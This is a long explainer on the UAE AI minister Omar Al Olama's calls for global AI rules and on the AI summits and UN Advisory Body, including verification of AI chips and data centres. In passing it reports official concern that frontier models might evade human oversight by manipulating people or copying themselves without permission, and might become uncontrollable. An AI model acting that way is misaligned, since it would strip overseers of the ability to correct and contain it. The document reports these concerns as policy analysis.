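# Omar Al Olama and international AI coordination: the AI summits, the UN and his calls for global rules

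## His case for global AI rules, May 2023 to January 2024

Omar Sultan Al Olama is the United Arab Emirates' minister of state for artificial intelligence. He took office in October 2017, and his official biography, the UAE Cabinet's *His Excellency Omar bin Sultan Al Olama*, describes him as the world's first minister for AI. In July 2020 the government added the digital economy and remote work to his portfolio, and in 2023 he also became director general of the Prime Minister's Office. The job is largely domestic and, according to the UAE government's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officer CAIO*, consists of bringing AI into public services and raising the digital economy's contribution to national output. He still held the post in July 2026, when The National (2026), an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reported on his speech to a UN meeting in Geneva.

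The UAE has about ten million people and an economy that has long run on oil. According to the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, its leaders want a place in an AI race that the United States and China dominate. A state research institute released the first of its Falcon language models in May 2023. In Axios' *UAE wants to disrupt the AI superpowers*, an interview from September of that year, Al Olama said he wanted the country to supply AI to states that cannot develop their own. In Gordon and Murray's *How the UAE plans to compete with the U.S. and China* (2023), he said "Our size is actually an enabler," because the UAE lacks the political and demographic obstacles that slow other countries down. The investment has grown a great deal since. mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE* (2025) announced a one-gigawatt computing cluster that the Emirati company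 G42 will build and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The UAE buys its chips abroad and hopes to sell its AI abroad, so it has an obvious interest in who writes the international rules.

### The uranium comparison

In May 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Al Olama called for a global coalition to regulate AI. He spoke at a forum organised by The National, in the same week that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate panel that regulating AI was "critical".

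According to The National, Al Olama argued that even if the UAE had the best safeguards of any country, AI going wrong in China, the US or Britain would still harm people in the UAE "because of our interconnectedness". A government therefore could not protect its population by acting alone. Nor could countries like his wait for technology executives to work out a plan with their lawmakers. Governments had to act together and be able to see what the others were doing. He compared this with the monitoring of uranium. If a country starts enriching it to weapons grade, he said, "whether they disclose or not, the world knows", and AI needs "the same level of rigour, the same level of oversight".

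The first half of his argument holds up without the nuclear parallel. It shows that national rules are insufficient, and he did not claim that they are useless. The second half requires more, because oversight of the nuclear kind needs something to inspect, while states can agree on common rules without any means of checking on one another. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. Others made the nuclear comparison too. Anna Makanju, then OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told a World Economic Forum programme that Altman often talked about "the IAEA model for AI", meaning the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate.

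IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material by weight against a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which nobody can rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium. For highly enriched uranium, in which the isotope uranium-235 makes up at least 20 percent, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Moore (2025) explains in *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* that the agency aims to visit each site often enough that a state could not divert a significant quantity between visits, so halving the figure for plutonium would about double the inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists the agency's methods as on-site inspections, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery.

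Even so, "the world knows" is too strong. The IAEA has had no access to key Iranian nuclear sites since Israel and the United States struck some of them in June 2025, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). In September 2026 France, Germany, Britain and the United States told the agency's board that it had "lost all visibility" of Iran's highly enriched uranium for over a year, according to their full statement in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Knowing that visibility has been lost is still useful, and the board referred Iran to the Security Council. But the agency cannot confirm that Iran has diverted none of the material. The IAEA works with the consent of states, so, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes, an "IAEA for AI" would face the same limit.

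Specialised chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examine what it would take to control all such chips, and the supply side looks promising. One company, TSMC, fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. Three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore track new chips from production onwards.

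Chips already in circulation are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Beyond that, detection depends mostly on a site's size. A data centre with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually pick out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents could escape notice if someone were determined to hide them.

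Counting chips also doesn't show what they are being used for. Enrichment is a property of the uranium itself, so an inspector can learn most of what he needs to know from a sample. A chip training a dangerous new model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, tries to address this problem by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, so that they could run existing models but not train large new ones. Some of the work that matters also needs hardly any hardware. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites an analysis which found that researchers had developed about half of the technical innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide.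 He knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful and expects new tools to make rules on AI credible without forcing states or firms to expose their secrets. That seems most plausible for the largest training runs, which need more chips than anyone can easily hide, and much less plausible for small projects. A coalition of the kind Al Olama wanted could probably monitor the biggest data centres, but it could not promise that the world would know "whether they disclose or not".

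In the remarks that The National printed, he did not say which of these things he had in mind. He did not name an inspectorate, a quantity to measure or a level that should trigger the alarm. He also did not say who would belong to the coalition or what would happen to a country that broke its rules. The vagueness is forgivable, because this was a conference talk and much of the detailed work on verification came later. But he was proposing a standard of vigilance without yet describing a mechanism for it.

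### "You can't govern AI"

On 11 October 2023, at the Dubai Assembly for Generative AI, Al Olama appeared to contradict his calls for global rules. Cabral's report for The National, *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI*, quotes him as saying, "You can't govern AI. It is impossible," and that anyone who claimed otherwise was "out of their minds". The Dubai Future Foundation, which organised the event and where Al Olama is deputy managing director, published its own account, *Forward-thinking governments are best positioned to lead the development of AI applications*. There he calls the global discussion on AI governance "a non-starter" and says, "Instead of attempting to govern the technology, we can govern the use cases."

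The foundation also issued a press release on Business Wire, *UAE Calls for Global Consensus on AI Governance*. It has the same quotation but omits the sentence "You cannot govern AI", which the foundation's other account includes in the middle of the quotation. Someone who read only the newspaper would think Al Olama considered governing AI impossible. He did say that, but in both of the foundation's accounts he urges countries to reach a consensus on AI governance sooner than they did on climate change.

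In the Axios interview a month earlier, Al Olama had also called early efforts at global rules a "non-starter", but because they did not include all the world powers and developing economies. His October objection was to what the rules would govern, so including more countries would not resolve it.

His reason in October was that AI "is not one tool or capability". He said a self-driving car needs very different governance from a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) or a computer vision system.

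A self-driving car does one job, on public roads. A transport regulator can set a standard for that job, such as how the car must behave when a sensor fails, and can then test cars against it, count collisions and withdraw a permit. Very little of this applies to a language model, which produces text. The worries there are false statements, leaked personal data or help with a crime, and the right regulator depends on who is using the model and for what. A bank that uses it to judge loan applications raises questions for a financial regulator, and a hospital that uses it to summarise patients' notes raises questions for a health regulator. Detailed rules covering both the car and the model would be full of requirements that made sense for only one of them, while rules general enough to fit both would require very little of either. This is a good argument against a single rulebook, and a practical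 one, because most governments already have the regulators needed.

But only one of the three items on his list, the self-driving car, is a use of AI. Language models and computer vision systems are technologies with many uses, and computer vision may well be a component of the car. A government that wrote separate rules for each item would therefore still be governing technologies in two of the three cases.

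### Whether the two positions fit together

The May and October statements imply different approaches. Nuclear inspectors monitor enrichment whatever purpose a state declares for it. They control a material and the equipment that makes it, long before anyone uses either. Governing use cases starts instead with how the technology is used.

One reading reconciles them. Nuclear safeguards allow civilian nuclear technology and aim to prevent one particular use, the bomb. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that states accept these safeguards in exchange for access to the civilian technology. A similar coalition for AI would agree on a short list of dangerous uses, watch for those across borders, and leave cars, clinics and banks to national regulators. Some of his October remarks fit this reading. According to Cabral, he asked in the same talk, "Can we wait 20 years to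 govern AI?" and said that would be too late, so he can hardly have thought governing AI impossible in every sense. One of the dangers he mentioned, a military drone that goes wrong, also involves a particular use of AI. But he did not spell out this reading himself in any of these reports.

Regulating only how AI is used is difficult for general-purpose models, which have no single use. Weapons-grade uranium has few uses besides weapons, so a state that produces it gives strong evidence of its intentions. But the same language model can draft a letter to a landlord and help someone write malicious software, so an inspector who finds the model learns almost nothing about what its owner intends. An authority that wanted to police only dangerous uses would have to read what people ask the model to do. Worldwide, that means monitoring an enormous number of conversations, and it fails once somebody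 runs a copy on a private machine. The alternative is to regulate the technology, by testing or restricting models before release or by limiting the computing power used to train them. Proposals for verifiable agreements mostly take this approach. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, for example, prohibits large-scale training whatever the developer means to do with the result.

His own argument from May makes the problem worse. A rule on use binds only the people who use AI within a country's borders, and he feared harm from outside them. This hardly matters for a driverless car, because a local authority can stop it on the road. But if someone in another country misused a model, the UAE's rules on use would protect the country no better than the "best guardrails" he had already called inadequate. The two positions are therefore consistent for AI products that do one job. For the general-purpose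 models that caused most of the alarm in 2023, however, the coalition would have to do at least some of what he said in October could not be done.

### The printing press and the case for learning first

His next well-known comparison, after uranium, warned against overregulation. On 28 November 2023, four weeks after the UAE had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risk, he spoke about the Ottoman Empire at the Fortune Global Forum in Abu Dhabi. "We overregulated a technology, which was the printing press," he said (Hetzner, *World’s first AI minister likens risk of overregulation to calligraphers*, 2023). In his telling, calligraphers asked the sultan, Selim I, to protect their jobs. Religious scholars warned that people would print false versions of the Quran, which Al Olama likened to today's misinformation. The sultan's advisers admitted that they did not know what the press would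 do, and proposed to ban it and see how other societies fared. He said the ban lasted 200 years.

The world restricts uranium for good reason, but the government in this story greatly harmed its own people by restricting the printing press. Anyone who accepts both comparisons needs a way to tell which technologies should be restricted. Governing use cases, as Al Olama advised in October, could provide one. A sultan who followed that advice would have punished the forging of Qurans and left the press alone. This approach works less well if the danger lies in AI's general abilities, and the uranium comparison suggests that in May Al Olama thought it might.

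Al Olama still argued that policymakers have to make sure companies competing to survive do not sacrifice the public for progress. He wanted to discuss how to "upskill professionals within governments" so that they regulate well. He also described a policy of offering workers whose jobs AI disrupts retraining, better tools or, if they are too old to retrain, early retirement.

He returned to the point about officials on 18 January 2024 at the World Economic Forum in Davos, where the news company GZERO Media had put him on a panel with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, and the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill. GZERO's article, *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*, paraphrases him as saying that countries cannot regulate AI in silos and that international collaboration is key, but that officials need to educate themselves first. It quotes only one sentence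 from him directly, a complaint that "certain players", whom it does not name, are "approaching this with ignorance". His advice is slightly at odds with his fear, three months earlier, that the world would take too long. It is easier to give in a country that has already begun training its officials. According to Axios, Oxford University has offered AI training to Emirati officials since 2018.

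## Bletchley Park and the UN Advisory Body, October 2023 to September 2024

On 11 October 2023 Al Olama told an audience in Dubai that nobody could govern AI. On 26 October the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed him to a group to advise on how the world should govern it. The following week he went to England for the first of the AI summits, at Bletchley Park.

### A minister in a personal capacity

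The group was the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, which Guterres convened for 12 months. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) lists Al Olama among the original appointees, and the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* includes his biography with those of the other members.

The National's *UAE minister Omar Al Olama to serve on UN's high-level AI Advisory* (2023) puts the Body's membership at 38, while the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI* puts it at 39, from 33 countries. The difference comes from the terms of reference, which provide for 38 members "as well as a member Secretary" and are annexed to the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy who later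 shared the Davos panel with Al Olama, is the only one of the 39 people on the original list with no country beside his name. His office housed the Body's secretariat, so he was probably the member Secretary, although the list does not give him that title. The UN had at first planned a group of up to 32 experts, according to an earlier page, the United Nations' *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*.

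Under the terms of reference, the Secretary-General chose the members from nominations by member states and a public call for candidates. The UN received over 2,000 nominations. *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do* (Henshall, 2023), published in Time, cites a senior UN official who said that Gill's office made the selection, with input from other UN organisations such as UNESCO. Al Olama's UN biography lists his government posts but not who nominated him.

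Members served "in their personal capacity", so they did not speak for their employers, who did not have to accept what the members agreed. It is harder to say what this means for a minister whose job is AI policy than for a professor, and Al Olama made little effort to keep the two roles apart. According to The National, he called his inclusion a reflection of the UAE's leading position in the field. In the same statement he hoped the Body would help to establish "a comprehensive governance system for AI-related fields", which is hard to reconcile with what he had said in Dubai two weeks before. The statement reads as if a press office prepared it, while the Dubai remarks came from a live talk, which may partly explain the difference.

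Other members had government jobs too. Carme Artigas, who became one of the two co-chairs, was Spain's secretary of state for digitalisation and AI when Guterres appointed her. The chairman of South Korea's data protection commission was a member, and so was the Singapore government's chief AI officer, He Ruimin. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, later described his membership as something her government had arranged, saying it had contributed by "asking our own chief AI officer to be involved", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *A Digital Future for All (afternoon sessions)* (2024). Because members served in a personal capacity, the Body's conclusions did not bind any government, even though some members were serving officials.

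### At Bletchley Park

The British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Duncan's *Bletchley Declaration targets 'harms' in a new age of AI* lists the UAE among the governments attending, and its photographs show Al Olama there, in one case beside Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. According to the caption of a Reuters photograph later published by the Atlantic Council, he spoke at the summit on 1 November.

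No transcript or quotation of what Al Olama said there appears to have been published, in English or in Arabic. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's eight roundtables, but he chaired none of them and the summaries do not attribute remarks to individual participants. They cover a wide range of views. Participants in the roundtable on losing control of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the time), which Teo chaired, raised the possibility of tighter restrictions on some development, or even a pause. Those at the policymakers' roundtable wanted regulation and innovation to "go hand in hand". Either could have been Al Olama's opinion, and the summaries contain no evidence favouring one over the other.

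### What the UAE endorsed

The Bletchley Declaration, which the UAE endorsed with 27 other countries and the European Union, is a clearer record, though of the government's position rather than Al Olama's. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) covers concerns such as bias, privacy and deceptive content, but its main subject is frontier AI. The governments warned that people might misuse the models on purpose, or that developers might lose control of the models because their aims do not match what humans intend. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI making disinformation worse. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

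They assign developers of frontier AI "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, which developers are to meet through testing, evaluations and "other appropriate measures". They only "encourage" developers to be transparent, as the context allows, about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. This wording is too weak to commit developers to transparency, although Duncan reported that the process would do so. No company is a party to the Declaration, and it contains no penalty for a company that doesn't disclose its plans.

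The governments committed themselves to little more. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, support an international network of safety research and meet again in 2024. Each would write its own policies, which they recognised "may differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They set no limits on what anyone may build and created no institution to carry out checks.

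The National reported that Al Olama had called in May for uranium-style oversight, which would have worked even if a country disclosed nothing. Under the Declaration, other governments learn only what developers and states choose to tell them. The governments did share his starting point, agreeing that many risks from AI are "inherently international in nature" and are best addressed through cooperation. The UAE had joined them in describing the problem as he did, but the Declaration provided none of the oversight he had asked for.

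The Declaration also fits poorly with Al Olama's advice in October to govern the uses of AI and not the technology. The governments defined the frontier by what a model can do, and the developer's responsibility to test it begins before anyone has put it to a particular use. But the Declaration isn't binding, so it didn't force the UAE to choose between the two approaches.

The Declaration did better on Al Olama's complaint in September that early efforts at global rules left out some world powers and developing economies. The United States and China both endorsed it, as did Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The weakness of the text probably helped, because governments gave up very little by endorsing it. In Arab News' *Experts hail Gulf involvement in groundbreaking AI agreement* (2023), Brijesh Singh, a consultant at the technology company Wipro, defended the Declaration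 because "intent is crucial" and saw it as a first step towards a global policy. In the same article, Eric Xing, president of Abu Dhabi's Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, welcomed the Gulf states' involvement but thought AI's present harms were "manageable" and not serious enough to justify severe restrictions.

Al Olama returned to the nuclear comparison at the Atlantic Council in April 2024, in the week that Microsoft announced a $1.5 billion investment in G42. This time he cited the Cold War, when adversaries talked to each other about "what should or should not be done". He argued that excluding anyone from the global conversation was a mistake because AI "can go sideways". He did not withdraw what he had said about uranium, but the new comparison required only talks between rivals, which are far easier to arrange than inspections. Such talks had already taken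 place at Bletchley Park, which American and Chinese officials both attended.

### The Advisory Body's seven recommendations

The Advisory Body published an interim report in December 2023 and *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024. It met in New York, Geneva and Singapore over its year of work. It consulted more than 2,000 people, according to its press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (United Nations, 2024).

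Its members concluded that the world has a "global governance deficit" in AI. They looked at which countries were party to seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, including the Bletchley Declaration. Seven countries, all rich, were party to all of the initiatives, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none. The UAE was not among the 118 because it had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration.

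The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made seven recommendations:

1. An international scientific panel of volunteer experts would publish a yearly survey of AI's capabilities, risks and uncertainties. It would also write quarterly digests on how AI could help development, and further reports when new risks emerged. One model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.
2. A policy dialogue would bring governments together twice a year, with companies and civil society, to compare their rules and discuss the panel's findings. They could also report serious AI incidents that had stretched their own agencies, if they wished to.
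3. A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards and identify gaps. Standards bodies had not agreed on what words such as "fairness" and "safety" mean when applied to AI.
4. A capacity development network would link training centres around the world. They would teach public officials about AI governance and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to computing power and data.
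5. A global fund would help to provide computing, data sets and testing tools for countries that could not get them otherwise. The Body noted that developing countries hosted none of the top 100 computing clusters capable of training large models.
6. A global data framework would set common standards for the origin and use of training data and supply model agreements for sharing data across borders. It would not create new legal rights over data.
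7. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other bodies, advise the Secretary-General and coordinate the UN's own work on AI.

Most of these proposals are about knowledge and access. The fund and the network would matter a great deal to a country with no computing power of its own, and the panel could give small governments independent advice about products they buy from abroad. But none of the seven bodies could inspect a data centre or penalise anyone. The closest proposal to the monitoring Al Olama had called for is the voluntary sharing of incidents in the policy dialogue.

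### The agency it did not recommend

The terms of reference invited the Body to give detailed recommendations on "the functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI. The Body considered the idea at some length and decided against it for the time being. It wrote that the case for an agency with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and member states had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The Body preferred proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

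It also examined the nuclear comparison and found it limited. Nuclear energy depends on well-defined processes and particular materials, and states control much of what is needed, whereas "AI" is a loose term for technologies with many applications, and private companies build many of the most powerful systems. The Body also expected that AI weapons, unlike nuclear weapons, would be neither expensive to make nor difficult to hide.

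This is a serious objection to what Al Olama had proposed in May, and it came from a group he belonged to. It is most persuasive for small models and for misuse of existing ones. The largest training runs use chips and data centres that Koopmanschap and Barten found much easier to trace, so the objection is weaker there. The Body treated weaponised AI as one category and so did not ask whether an agency could start with those runs.

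The advisory body left open the possibility of creating an agency later. If the risks became more serious and more concentrated, it wrote, states might need an institution that could monitor dangerous systems, investigate reports of misuse, verify that countries were keeping their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. It suggested some possible triggers: the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain, the deployment of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state, and signs of "superintelligence", which it did not think any 2024 system showed. In the meantime, the scientific panel could monitor developments.

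The weakness of this plan is timing, as the Body recognised. It warned that AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, so states that wait until they can see a threat may be too late to deal with it. An agency also takes years to negotiate and staff. The first trigger is vague as well. A "prospect" of uncontrollable AI could mean an imminent danger, in which case the condition for an agency might not be met until it was too late. If it means a distant possibility, the condition may already have been met in 2023, when the governments at Bletchley agreed that problems of control might arise.

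None of these judgments can be attributed to Al Olama personally, because the report gives a "majority consensus" and no member had to endorse every point. He may have argued unsuccessfully for an agency, or agreed that the time was wrong.

### Whose interests were at the table

One obvious criticism of the Advisory Body is that some members were advising on rules for their own industry. James Manyika, the other co-chair, was a senior vice president at Google. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer was a member, and so was Mira Murati, then chief technology officer of OpenAI. A similar criticism applies to some of the officials, including Al Olama, whose job is to promote AI in a country that hopes to sell it abroad.

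Henshall reported that when journalists asked about conflicts of interest, a senior UN official replied that impartiality would "come about organically" from bringing various interests together. This argument has some merit. A body without companies would have known less about frontier models, and the governments that had to carry out its advice might have ignored a report by professors alone. The interim report also shows some sign of competing interests. According to Tech Policy Press' *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, the interim report seems to welcome "self-regulatory initiatives" by industry early on, but later warns that AI governance in many jurisdictions can amount to developers policing themselves.

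But companies and governments both had reason to oppose an agency, since companies would face inspections and governments would have to pay for them and submit to them. Their interests did not cancel out on this question, so the official's reply is weakest where the Body was most cautious.

That doesn't show that self-interest decided the matter. Going by the posts on the UN's list, academics and people from civil society made up more than half of the members, enough to outvote the companies and governments together. The Body's own explanation, that states did not want an agency, is also plausible. Even an advisory group made some states nervous. *UN Attempts AI Power Grab. The West Is Unhappy*, published by the American think tank CEPA, describes the United States and its allies as worried about the UN's involvement. A proposal for inspectors would have had little chance in 2024. The Body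 could still have set out a fuller design for an agency, as its terms of reference allowed, and left it to governments to refuse.

### New York, September 2024

Two days after the final report came out, Al Olama spoke at "A Digital Future for All", a UN event in New York. He sat on a panel of ministers and officials discussing the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that world leaders were about to adopt. Other members of the Advisory Body presented its report on a later panel.

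According to the transcript on Digital Watch, he spoke twice, both times briefly. The moderator asked how the UAE combines rapid adoption of AI with keeping people safe, but he didn't say how the UAE keeps AI safe. He said the country had gone in 50 years from having no paved roads or university graduates to being one of the world's most advanced, through digital development "on steroids", and that there was "no excuse" for not helping more countries do the same. Borrowing from Barack Obama, he said he wanted to move from "yes we can" to "yes we will". He also called for action on "the recommendations that the panel is making towards the global south", presumably meaning the Advisory Body's.

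He had to leave early, and the moderator invited a last comment. He called the Compact "a great starting point for the action to follow". He said that AI "crosses borders, and there needs to be cooperation", and that the UAE would be "a big supporter" of the UN's roadmap. In May 2023 he had used the same premise, that AI crosses borders, to demand oversight as rigorous as that of uranium. In New York he mentioned neither inspections nor an agency, though two short answers on a crowded stage are weak evidence that he had changed his mind. He was also speaking for his government ("The UAE, we believe") rather than as a member of the Body.

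According to Digital Watch's summary of the event, both he and Artigas stressed the UN's "unique position" to lead on AI governance. In the transcript, only Artigas makes that argument, but she said the Body did not think the UN was "the right place to regulate AI at a global level", only that it was the right place to encourage collaboration. Heads of state adopted the Compact by consensus the next day, according to draft slides from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The UN later created versions of the Body's first two recommendations, the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

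## Later summits and the UAE's official position, May 2024 to February 2026

The second AI summit met in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, while the Advisory Body was still at work. Governments there issued two main agreements, which both appear in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration on the first day, without the UAE. The next day, ministers from 27 countries, including the UAE, and the EU agreed a longer statement.

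The UAE's absence from the first agreement probably means little. The ten countries included were the G7 plus Australia, Singapore and South Korea, and they appear to be the ones that were invited. India and Switzerland, both hosts of later summits, were also missing. But being absent left the UAE out of the leaders' plan for an international network on AI safety science, whose members would exchange test methods, data sets and information about models.

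The ministers were more specific about the dangers than the leaders were. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they described two abilities that could make a frontier model severely dangerous. A model might give meaningful help to terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for example by manipulating people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers on the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without precautions, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

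Al Olama's uranium comparison in 2023 lacked a threshold, among other things, and the Seoul ministers were at least looking for one. However, they left each government to manage the risks in its own jurisdiction. They wanted to promote "credible external evaluations" of frontier models, but presumably meant evaluators from outside the company, since they did not mention inspectors from abroad. A threshold based on a model's abilities also fits badly with Al Olama's advice to govern use cases, because it applies before anyone uses the model.

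The statement was issued on behalf of "the Ministers" of 27 countries but names no individual minister, so it does not show whether Al Olama was in Seoul.

In the same month the UAE joined the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group. The G7 began the process in 2023, under Japan's presidency, and its best-known product is a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Friends Group is for governments outside the G7 that support the process. Joining commits a country to very little, because the code is voluntary and addressed to developers. Al Olama spoke about the importance of the UAE's selection, according to The National's *UAE selected for Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group*. Later, in New Delhi, he spoke less favourably of the process.

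### The Cabinet's foreign policy on AI

In October 2024, about a month after the Advisory Body published its final report, the UAE Cabinet approved an official foreign policy on AI. Al Olama's office had drafted it with the office of Omran Sharaf, the assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Cabinet approves UAE’s stance on AI Policy* (2024) lists the policy's six principles as advancement, cooperation, community, ethics, sustainability and security.

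The policies themselves are more interesting. The ministry counts five but lists six, two of which are nearly identical. The UAE will:

- take part in international AI forums to shape future standards and guidelines;
- argue for transparency and "built-in checkpoints within AI tools", so that governments can enforce ethical standards;
- support international alliances to govern, secure and develop AI;
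- back international rules under which a country must answer for building AI tools that "could cause harm or destabilization";
- encourage joint research that promotes peace and stability.

The policy on accountability goes well beyond anything the UAE had endorsed at a summit. At Bletchley Park and in Seoul, governments gave developers a particular responsibility for safety. Under this policy, a country would be accountable for developing a harmful tool even if nobody had used it yet. This is close to what Al Olama wanted in May 2023 and goes further than anything the Advisory Body had recommended.

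Like the uranium comparison, the ministry's announcement sets out a clear ambition but no mechanism for achieving it. It does not mention a court, an inspectorate or a penalty that would hold anyone to account. It also does not define harm, so a tool that "could" cause harm might be any capable language model, including those the UAE builds itself.

The checkpoints are harder to interpret. A checkpoint could be a record that regulators can read, a filter that blocks certain requests or a switch that turns the tool off. The policy may fill a gap in the argument Al Olama had made in Dubai a year earlier, although it at first seems to contradict him because any of these checkpoints would be part of the technology. A checkpoint inside a general-purpose model could show an authority how people use it, but this would involve a good deal of surveillance. It would also work poorly for models that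 anyone can download and modify, because a user could remove the checkpoint.

In the remarks the ministry quoted, Al Olama said that the UAE had become "a significant player in the global governance of artificial intelligence" and was helping to define its standards. He did not discuss either policy, and the ministry does not say which office wrote which. The commitments can therefore be attributed only to the Cabinet, and his office's role in them is unknown.

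### Paris, February 2025

France called the Paris summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, the "AI Action Summit", whereas the one at Bletchley Park had been an "AI Safety Summit". Two Swiss departments that hoped to bring a later summit to Geneva described the change in a June 2025 paper to their government, which has since been made public, UVEK and EDA's *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz* (2026). They wrote that Paris had shifted the focus from risks to opportunities and to presenting France as a centre of innovation, and that the United States, the EU, India, Canada and France had competed with promises of investment in the hundreds of billions.

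The UAE, China and India signed the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), but the United States and Britain did not. The list of signatories names only countries and organisations, so it does not show who represented the UAE or whether Al Olama attended.

The signatories' priorities were wider access to AI, innovation, jobs, sustainability and international cooperation. They still wanted AI to be safe, and they commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on it. But they set no thresholds for severe risk and did not mention the proposals that the Seoul ministers had hoped to bring. In May, the UAE and many other countries had endorsed the plan to bring those proposals. Nine months later, they endorsed a statement that omitted it. The signatories did reaffirm their commitment to start the UN's Scientific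 Panel and Global Dialogue.

The Paris statement also covers only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". The summits therefore excluded an example Al Olama had given in October 2023 of what worried him, a military drone that goes wrong.

### New Delhi, February 2026

Al Olama attended the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, which ran from 16 to 20 February 2026. On 19 February he sat on a panel with Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister. The transcript is in Digital Watch's *Conversation* (2026).

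The moderator, Samir Saran of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, began with the "diffusion" of AI, or how widely people adopt it. Al Olama said the UAE ranked first in the world in Microsoft's report on the subject. He said other countries wanted economic gains or political advantages from AI, while the UAE mainly wanted a better quality of life and expected the other benefits to follow. The UAE has also invested heavily in selling AI abroad, so his contrast is somewhat too favourable to his own government.

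He praised Prime Minister Narendra Modi for wanting India to champion the global South, transparent AI and open-source systems. He found this "reassuring" in a world of "haves and have nots", and readily placed the UAE among the haves. Open-source AI helps countries that cannot build their own, since they can run and adapt a model without asking its developer. But built-in checkpoints and uranium-style oversight would work worst for open-source AI. He was not asked about this trade-off and did not mention it.

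On cooperation, he said that governments and companies used to talk about AI fairly openly, but that powerful language models had made them more secretive. He said the world needed "a convener". He cited the Cold War, as he had at the Atlantic Council in 2024, but this time he added a role for the UAE. Rivals had discussed nuclear weapons in places like Switzerland, he said, and the UAE could now be such a place for AI. It could also amplify the voices of countries left out of the discussion, such as those in Latin America and the Caribbean. He gave the G20 and the "Hiroshima Accords" as examples of meetings with only 20 or 25 countries in the room. He presumably meant the Hiroshima AI Process, whose Friends Group the UAE had joined. He had made the same complaint about exclusion to Axios in September 2023, and it is one of his most consistent positions.

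When Saran asked about regulation, Al Olama said that no single model fits every country and that no country would get its rules right at the first attempt. He said that when ChatGPT came out, a European country he declined to name, presumably Italy, had banned it, while the UAE's Cabinet encouraged as many people as possible to use it. If harm appeared, the UAE would respond with "gradual restriction rather than going from zero to 100". He contrasted this with social media, where governments had waited 15 years and now saw no answer except restriction. He said regulators should assess a technology constantly and tighten the rules slowly so that they never have to go to extremes.

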